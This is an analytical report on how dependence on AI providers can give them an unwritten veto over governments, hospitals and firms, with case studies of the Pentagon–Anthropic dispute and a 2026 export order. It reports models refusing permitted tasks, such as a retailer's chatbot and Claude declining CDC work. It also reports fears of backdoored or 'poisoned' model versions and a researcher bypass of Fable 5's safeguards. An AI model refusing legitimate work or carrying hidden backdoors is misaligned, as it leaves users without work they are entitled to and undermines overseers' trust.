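# How reliance on one AI provider can give it a veto over governments, hospitals and firms

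## How reliance on a supplier becomes power over the customer

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer is free to leave a supplier but would lose too much by leaving. It is an old problem in business software, and artificial intelligence has given it a new form. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the large general-purpose models that draft text, write code and summarise records. These companies are the providers, and each controls access to its own models. Downstream institutions are the government bodies, hospitals and firms that run their work on a model they do not control.

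An AI provider can gain the power to stop or change what a customer does, such as how a ministry drafts its rules or how a hospital writes its patient notes, if the institution would rather give way than go without the model. This power is an unwritten veto, because it comes from the difficulty of leaving the provider and not from any law or rule. Its strength depends on the switching time, which is how long the institution needs to move its work to another supplier and check that everything still works, and on the notice period, which is the time between the announcement of a change and the day it takes effect. It also matters who makes the decision, because that is not always the provider.

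### How institutions reach a model

The simplest route is a hosted service. The institution's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to the provider's machines, which run the model and return an answer. The institution never holds a copy of the model, and the service may use more than one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI can therefore change what a customer gets without any change to the customer's own software.

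Many institutions buy access to AI models through a cloud company rather than directly from the provider, often under a contract they already have, but they still depend on the provider. When a US export restriction applied to some of Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses that used them through the major cloud platforms lost access too. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, this happened because the legal duty lay on the model's supplier, not on the platforms or their customers.

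Other institutions rely on a model indirectly, because the vendor of their records system, office suite or customer-service chatbot has built another company's model into it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps these supply chains and finds several layers between a trained model and its user: companies that supply computing power, intermediaries that adapt or monitor models, and vendors that sell the finished product. The paper describes a hypothetical retailer that hires a chatbot vendor. Shoppers ask about cleaners, BB guns or sex toys, which are reasonable questions in that shop, but the model refuses to answer because its provider does not accept those topics. The retailer's contract is with the chatbot vendor, so it has nobody to complain to who could change the rule.

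An institution can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, and run it on its own machines. It then no longer needs a daily connection to a provider, though it may still be dependent in other ways. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open AI search, argues that weights alone may give too little control, partly because incomplete records of the training data make it hard to check licensing and privacy.

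### What ties an institution to one model

After an institution has used a model for a year, its staff have written prompts, the standing instructions that go with each request, and adjusted them until that model gave usable answers. They have also written tests for the output and based the pass marks on what the model could do. An equally capable rival model may fail those tests because it lays out a table differently or interprets an ambiguous instruction another way.

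Some institutions also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples, and they cannot move a fine-tuned version of a closed model to a competitor. Others have indexed their archives with a provider's embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Another provider's model produces different numbers, so an institution that switches has to process its whole archive again. Security approval can also tie an institution to a provider, regardless of the product's quality. If the institution must clear a product before using it with confidential data, it has to clear a competitor's product separately.

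Switching providers can thus mean retraining, fresh evaluation, rebuilt workflows and new instruction for staff, a burden that Hopkins and colleagues think may deter even well-resourced organisations. Switching is harder still when the provider bundles the model with analytics and developer tools that become part of daily operations. An auditor could measure much of this. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) lists some possible measures: the fine-tuning work and software wrappers that fit only one provider, the cost of moving data out and retraining, and how often customers switch or put the contract out to new bids.

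Know-how is harder to audit because people who work with a model learn its strengths, its failures and how to get good work out of it, but could not write most of this down. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, call the result learning-based lock-in and build a two-period mathematical model of it. In the first period, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI model, and a customer adapts that model to its own product. A rival developer enters in the second period. The customer's experience makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt further but doesn't help with the rival's, whereas public disclosure helps with both.

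The developer's best policy depends on how much the customer learns. If learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, discloses everything and lets the customer switch when the rival appears. If learning is somewhat stronger, it still charges a high fee but withholds information to keep the rival's model hard to adopt. If learning is very strong, it cuts the fee to encourage heavy early use, which builds the experience that later keeps the customer from switching.

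In Xu and colleagues' theoretical model, a developer charges a low early fee when it expects to keep the customer. A very low price therefore does not necessarily mean that a ministry is buying in a competitive market and can leave whenever it likes. The theory covers only one customer, one incumbent and one rival, and real markets have more of each. Still, it gives buyers a reason to ask how much of their staff's experience would carry over to another AI model, because the more carries over, the more easily they can leave.

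Customers may be less tied to their AI providers than this suggests. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on AI infrastructure is easier to escape than dependence on a business application, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the customer's own code stays portable. This is persuasive for a software firm that owns its code and calls a model through an API. It is much less persuasive for a hospital if the model sits inside a vendor's records system, and the paper itself says that vendors add to switching costs when they embed AI features in their products. Customers' behavior when a provider retires a model is better evidence than either argument.

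### The levers, and what does not count as a veto

A provider can act on a customer in several ways. It can change the terms, above all the usage policy, which is the contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. Adding to that list can turn work that was allowed last month into a breach of contract. The model, or a filter around it, can also refuse a request. The filter is often a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The provider can retire a version of the model, shutting it down permanently so that every request to it fails. It can also cut off one customer, or a whole class of customers, while the model keeps running for others.

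Raising prices is the mildest way for a supplier to use its power, since a customer with money can pay. In January 2025 Google built its AI features into the business plans of Workspace, its office suite, and charged customers $2 a month more. The increase was small, but customers had no part in the decision and, as Hopkins and colleagues note, could not opt out.

A provider can give months of warning before it retires a model or raises prices, but an institution learns what the model will refuse only when a refusal interrupts its work.

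When a data centre fails by accident, a hospital loses its model just as it would if the supplier cut it off. The outage is not a veto, because nobody chose to withdraw the service and no concession would restore it. It does show the hospital how long its wards could manage without the model during a cut-off.

A seller's ordinary right to decline business is harder to distinguish from a veto, because the legal right stays the same as leaving the seller becomes more difficult. If a caterer refuses to serve a party conference, the party can hire another caterer. A ministry can usually do much the same if an AI provider turns it down before it has built anything. Two years later, the same refusal could halt the ministry's work, and the mere prospect of it could change what the ministry does.

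Some would take away the provider's right to refuse service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI providers to electric utilities, which cannot cut off a defence contractor for making something they disapprove of. It interprets the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a demand that the vendor give up its discretion over service to lawful users. The comparison is only partly right, because a model does part of the customer's work itself, while electricity is the same whatever it powers. The provider may also have said before the contract was signed which work it would not do. A limit that both sides accepted while the customer could still go elsewhere is a term of sale, but the same limit looks much more like a veto if the provider introduces it after the customer has committed itself.

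### Three possible holders

The provider is the obvious holder of the veto. It writes the usage policy, sets the retirement dates and can close an account.

A government can order an AI provider under its authority to stop serving a customer. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. Institutions nearly everywhere else therefore depend on the commercial decisions of foreign firms and the regulatory decisions of foreign states. A government can also restore access to trusted partners first, which lets it use the model as leverage in matters unrelated to software. A provider acting alone has little of this power. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) attribute a dominant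 country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships, such as loans, trade and technology.

The model's trained behaviour counts as a holder of this power only in a loose sense. People at the provider chose the training, but when the model declines a request, no person makes that decision, and perhaps nobody at the company knows it has happened. It still deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. A customer can negotiate with a company and lobby a government, but when the model refuses, the customer can only reword the request or find someone able to change the model.

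A model's trained behaviour can also affect more customers than any one contract covers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, argues that a small group of providers and countries defines the choices built into models for everyone. Separate versions for each region are costly, so a provider might apply the strictest government's rules to all its users. As evidence, the paper cites an older precedent, Google's censoring of search results to stay in the Chinese market. This precedent shows that a large market can change a supplier's behaviour, but it does not show whether one country's rules have already shaped the answers a hospital gets in another.

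### Hirschman on the power to interrupt trade

The economist Albert O. Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how dependence on trade gives one country power over another. Any sovereign state can stop its own exports and imports at any time. Stopping trade hurts both partners, but seldom equally. If one country can find new buyers and suppliers within weeks, while the other would need years and lose whole industries in the meantime, the first has influence over the second. Hirschman held that this influence grows with how much the weaker partner gains from the trade and how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped. The stronger country can have this influence without stopping trade, because its partner can foresee the harm and act accordingly.

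For AI, this means that a provider's power over a customer grows with the usefulness of its model. A model that saves a hospital nothing gives its provider no hold over the hospital. Size is also a poor guide to power. Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade and found that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy, according to Harvard's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their measure covers trade as a whole, so a country can be weaker than expected on it and still be very strong in one input that its partners cannot replace. Frontier models are a plausible example for the United States.

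Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, is a set of critical notes on his own 1945 argument and its focus on unequal trade relations. Such inequality can shrink, because a customer that knows it is dependent has good reason to look for alternatives, and a supplier with thousands of other accounts may not be watching it closely.

### Pettit on power that nobody uses

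For Hirschman, the power matters because of what the stronger party can get with it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that the power is wrong even if it is never used. In the republican tradition of political thought that he helped revive, a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with their choices at will. The usual example is a slave with a kindly master, who is still a slave even if never beaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that neorepublicans therefore think only outside checks on the powerful reduce domination, and that self-restraint does not.

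On this view, a provider can have power over a customer even if its record is good. A hospital with an entirely reasonable provider must still plan around what the provider might do next year. It may drop a project that it expects the provider to dislike, and no log will record the decision. Pettit's theory is about agents, and an organisation whose members share intentions can count as an agent, so the theory plausibly applies to a ministry or a hospital. Such an organisation's freedom probably matters less for its own sake than for the sake of the citizens or patients who rely on its judgment.

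The republican theory of freedom seems to condemn much of ordinary commerce, since any important supplier, from the electricity company to the payroll firm, can hurt its customers by stopping service. Paul Sagar's *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that if freedom requires that nobody even could interfere arbitrarily, then markets leave the vast majority of people alive today in the dominated position of slaves. Sagar took this as a reason to doubt the theory. Philosophers call the wider difficulty the problem of cheap domination, in which the charge of domination applies to so much of ordinary life that it is no longer a meaningful criticism.

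Frank Lovett, another neorepublican, answers that someone who can easily find an equally good job has low exit costs, and so depends too little on their present employer to be dominated. Similarly, a stationery supplier that can stop delivering tomorrow does not dominate a ministry that can easily buy elsewhere. Lovett's exit costs correspond to Hirschman's variable, the difficulty of adjusting. On this view, domination comes in degrees, and some ordinary suppliers do dominate their customers. That seems right, and the legal duties of electricity companies suggest that lawmakers have sometimes thought so too.

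Lovett and Pettit disagree about how to reduce domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett argued in his earlier work that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the weaker side did not help write them. Pettit holds that the people subject to power should control it. A notice clause that a court will enforce would satisfy Lovett to a fair degree, but it would not satisfy Pettit if the provider wrote it alone and gave the customer no chance to negotiate.

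### A worked example

A small formula shows how switching time and notice combine. It is this report's own simplification, and all its figures are invented. Suppose a provider makes a demand and will withdraw the model if the customer refuses. The customer compares the cost of giving way with the cost of leaving, and gives way to any demand that costs less than

S + L × max(0, T − N) + D

S is the one-off cost of switching, and L is the loss for each month without service. T is the switching time and N is the notice period, both in months, so the gap in service lasts T − N months. If the notice period is longer than the switching time, there is no gap and the term is zero. D is the lasting loss from using a worse substitute.

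Take a customer with S = $2 million, L = $1.5 million, T = 4 months and D = $1 million.

| Notice | Months without service | Largest demand the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $9 million |
| 2 months | 2 | $6 million |
| 12 months | 0 | $3 million |

Suppose the provider now imposes new terms that would cost this customer $5 million. The customer accepts them if it gets no notice or two months' notice, but leaves if it gets twelve months' notice, even though everything else is the same.

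Notice stops helping once it covers the switching time, so four months would have lowered the ceiling to $3 million just as twelve did. That $3 million is S + D, which only cheaper switching or a better substitute can reduce. Giving in does not lower the ceiling either, and the provider can make another demand next year, when the staff will know its model even better.

This calculation overstates the provider's power in that it ignores the harm to the provider of carrying out the threat. A provider that drops a customer loses that customer's fees and alarms its other customers, so a demand close to the ceiling may be a bluff. The calculation also understates the provider's power over customers such as hospitals and benefits offices. For them, L stands for late diagnoses and missed payments, and managers who cannot put a price on those will treat L as enormous. Any gap between T and N then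 outweighs everything else in the calculation.

The figures also depend on who holds the veto. A customer facing a demand from one provider might be able to switch to any rival's model, but one facing an order from the provider's government needs a supplier outside that government's reach, and there are far fewer of those. If finding one took ten months instead of four, and the lasting loss rose to $3 million, the ceiling without notice would rise from $9 million to $20 million. When the veto comes from the model's trained behaviour, the outcome depends on how differently rivals have trained their models. If they all refuse the same request, the customer won't get its answer even if it pays the full cost of switching.

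## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over terms of use, 2025 to 2026

In early 2026 the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over two uses of Claude that Anthropic's terms did not allow. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic sued in two courts. The emails, memoranda and sworn statements in those cases make it possible to check whether the company had that power.

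### From the first contracts to the break

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the largely undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The department accessed these models through other companies' platforms, under a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

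For about two years the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for eighteen months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

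In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. It wanted a clause that would let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use the AI in any way the law allows, even if the provider's usage policy forbids it.

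Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about the two limits by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He offered more than once to help the department switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to.

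Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

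Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The company received the formal letter on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

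### Whether Anthropic had a veto

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic, by insisting on terms stricter than the law, "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He warned that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if it felt the department had crossed its red lines. The department would then be relying on a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

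He pointed to two episodes. At a meeting on 4 December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record named the contractor as Palantir and linked the episode to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal ruling by the news blog Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

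The district court found nothing to support the fear that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Once Anthropic delivers the model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Amodei had also told the department before the break that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation. The government offered no evidence against the technical account. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

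A provider in this position cannot stop a mission. If it somehow learned of a breach, it could sue, decline to renew the contract or withhold the next model, but each of these would probably take longer than a military operation. It has much less power here than over a customer that uses a hosted service.

The government had a stronger argument about future models. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, stressed that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude. The judges wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version. According to Bot Mutiny, the court added that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A copy of Claude that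 Anthropic cannot alter or switch off protects the department against a sudden cut-off, but it soon falls behind newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train later versions of Claude.

The department is also reasonably well protected against that, because it and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before it goes into service, and the department decides when to adopt it. Tests may miss a subtle flaw. But if a new version refuses too much, the department can keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier, so it largely controls how long it has to switch.

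The strongest reason to doubt that Anthropic held a veto is that the department didn't give way. Three days after the ultimatum, Hegseth ordered it to drop Claude. He seems to have been right about the other vendors, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Another reason is that the department, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms, having accepted Claude with both limits in place.

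Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon could not easily replace Anthropic. A buyer with equally good substitutes has little reason to threaten a supplier with compulsion, and both Trump and Hegseth wanted months of continued service. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. If the company had been able and willing to withdraw at once, the department might have struggled for a few months. Anthropic therefore had at most a weak and temporary veto, and it offered to help the department switch providers, which would end that veto.

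### What stopped and what kept running

President Trump gave civilian agencies almost no notice before ordering them to stop using Anthropic's models. GSA suspended all of the models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, on the day of the order. The Treasury had none left in its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work that used an Anthropic model. On 2 March, after the order had gone out, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

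These dates, all from the district court's order, show how fast an agency can stop using a model, but not how fast it can replace one. One Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, which suggests that switching a single application was manageable, but the court did not record how long the switch took.

The military's 180-day deadline was 1 September, but the order does not give the date on which the department finished. The department may even have had little incentive to hurry. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a litigation database, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government's lawyers later told the district court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Signing up a new supplier took hours, but how long the department needed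 to move and check its work remains unknown.

The courts also interrupted the removal. On 26 March the district court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first of two designations, but did not require the department to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. After the two decisions Anthropic could not take defence contracts but could work for other agencies, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

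While the government was removing one Anthropic model from some offices, it was bringing a newer one, Mythos, into others. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports in the court file, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, were starting to deploy the model.

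### The customer's power over the provider

Hegseth ordered military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including business that had nothing to do with defence. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. By then, several law firms had warned clients about the order, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, which described them as fearful and confused.

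Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. As the plaintiff, it had reason to estimate high, and the government pointed to reports that its revenue was still growing in the spring. The district court gave those reports little weight because its own injunction had held the measures back since March. Even a narrower designation can frighten customers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the government's win in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

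Hegseth combined separate threats at home, much as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe dominant countries doing abroad. A private customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can withdraw its own business. Hegseth could also threaten Anthropic's sales to every company that sold to the Pentagon. The government had other tools too, such as the export order it issued in June 2026.

Hegseth's two threats make much more sense as bargaining tools than as judgments about risk. Using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Either might have given the Pentagon Claude without its limits. Talks continued after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

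The department could turn to OpenAI, while Anthropic risked losing customers who had no part in the dispute. By Hirschman's test, the government therefore had far more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over it. The department still did not get the clause it wanted, because Anthropic chose to face the losses and a lawsuit rather than agree to it.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

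| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The government, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The government acted over a contract term |
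| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Having it afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Congress wrote § 3252 to deal with covert acts such as hacking, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. She reasoned that many suppliers of defence software could put something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would work, but the court's record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

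Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers as president, and left the department free to pick another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has the broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it requires no bad motive. He read "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, which includes making it decline some tasks. The definition therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology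 trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, quotes this line in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The wide latitude Katsas gave the department on national security affected the rest of the ruling, which allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. The department had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires. The majority held that any mistake there was harmless because Anthropic got the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June. The outcome was not a great surprise, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) had reported after the May hearing that Katsas and Rao questioned whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all.

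Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the same hearing, Law & Crime reported, she had spoken of Hegseth's "spectacular overreach". She reasoned that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. This list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read manipulation as also requiring deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think Congress meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

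That is a serious objection to the majority's reading. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so by Katsas's definitions almost any of them could be a supply chain risk, and the Secretary could choose which one to exclude. The statute does require the Secretary to find first that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But if a court accepts that a wish for a clean break meets that test, the requirement does little to limit the Secretary's choice.

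The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The dates give Katsas some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation over a contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, although Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject. The scale of the response supports Lin, because a dispute about a military contract does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to give up Claude, or why defence contractors had to stop trading with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the supply chain, so contract terms may explain that measure and anger may explain the others.

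Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the designation under § 4713 stays in force.

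### Whether a supplier should set limits on an elected government

The government saw the dispute as a question of democratic control of the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but neither can remove Amodei. Anthropic also wrote its own terms, and a phrase such as "mass surveillance" is imprecise. An officer who has to follow those terms may have to guess what the phrase covers or ask the company.

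Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the appeal, emphasises this uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying critical AI and then keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

Michael's account of the December meeting is the best evidence for this view. Under a flat ban, commanders know in advance what they can't use Claude for and can plan around it. If they have to phone for an exception, a company executive gets a say while the operation waits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the call would have loosened a ban without requiring new approval for uses that were already allowed. Even so, a general would be right to prefer a fixed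 rule to exceptions granted by phone.

The argument from democracy is not enough to support the government's position, though. Amodei publicly agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a company refuses to sell its product for a particular use, the government keeps all its authority as long as it can buy that capability elsewhere or build it. Elected officials have no general right to a company's product on their own terms unless a legislature has given them one. The argument would be much stronger if no one else could supply the department, because the company's policy would then in effect determine what the armed forces could do.

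Amodei's first argument for the two limits was that the law has gaps. An "any lawful use" clause protects citizens only as well as the law does, and lawmakers wrote the surveillance rules before AI could analyse personal data on today's scale. Until lawmakers update those rules, a contract term may be the only restraint. Anthropic also based its case on what it knew about how its models fail.

That knowledge supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the one on surveillance. The weapons limit is a technical warning, like a manufacturer's statement that its crane cannot lift ten tonnes. It should lapse once the models are capable enough, and the department can test the claim, as it does with each new model. The surveillance limit rests mainly on a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid. Anthropic has no special standing to make that judgment for the country, though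 it may reasonably refuse to take part.

Another weakness of a private limit as a check on the state is that it works best where it is hardest to justify. If the customer can leave easily, it takes the work to a competitor. OpenAI's deal reportedly included its own "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. If the customer cannot leave, the limit holds, but it gives unelected people an unwritten veto.

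Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from seeking the two uses elsewhere, but it had the benefit of opening them to public debate. Retired senior officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. Designation puts that benefit at risk, because a supplier that could lose its defence business and frighten its other customers by proposing a limit may not propose one, even when its engineers know that the model is not fit for the job.

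## Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the US export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from every foreign national, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic was over the terms of their contract. This time the institutions that lost access had no dispute with Anthropic or the US government, and many were outside the United States.

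### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a government licence. A person close to the company said it had ninety minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models that evening.

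On 26 June Lutnick let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, roughly a hundred of them according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. For customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic said only that access would return "as quickly as possible".

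| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | General public | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | Export order | Suspended | Suspended |
| 26 June | Partial approval | Suspended | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Suspended until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Service resumes | General public | Approved US organisations |

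Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations even after it no longer needed a licence. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, according to Lutnick's final letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 restricted. The agreement therefore preserved part of the restriction that the government had first imposed by order.

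### The security dispute

The department acted after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

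Anthropic called the weakness narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over weaknesses this narrow would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

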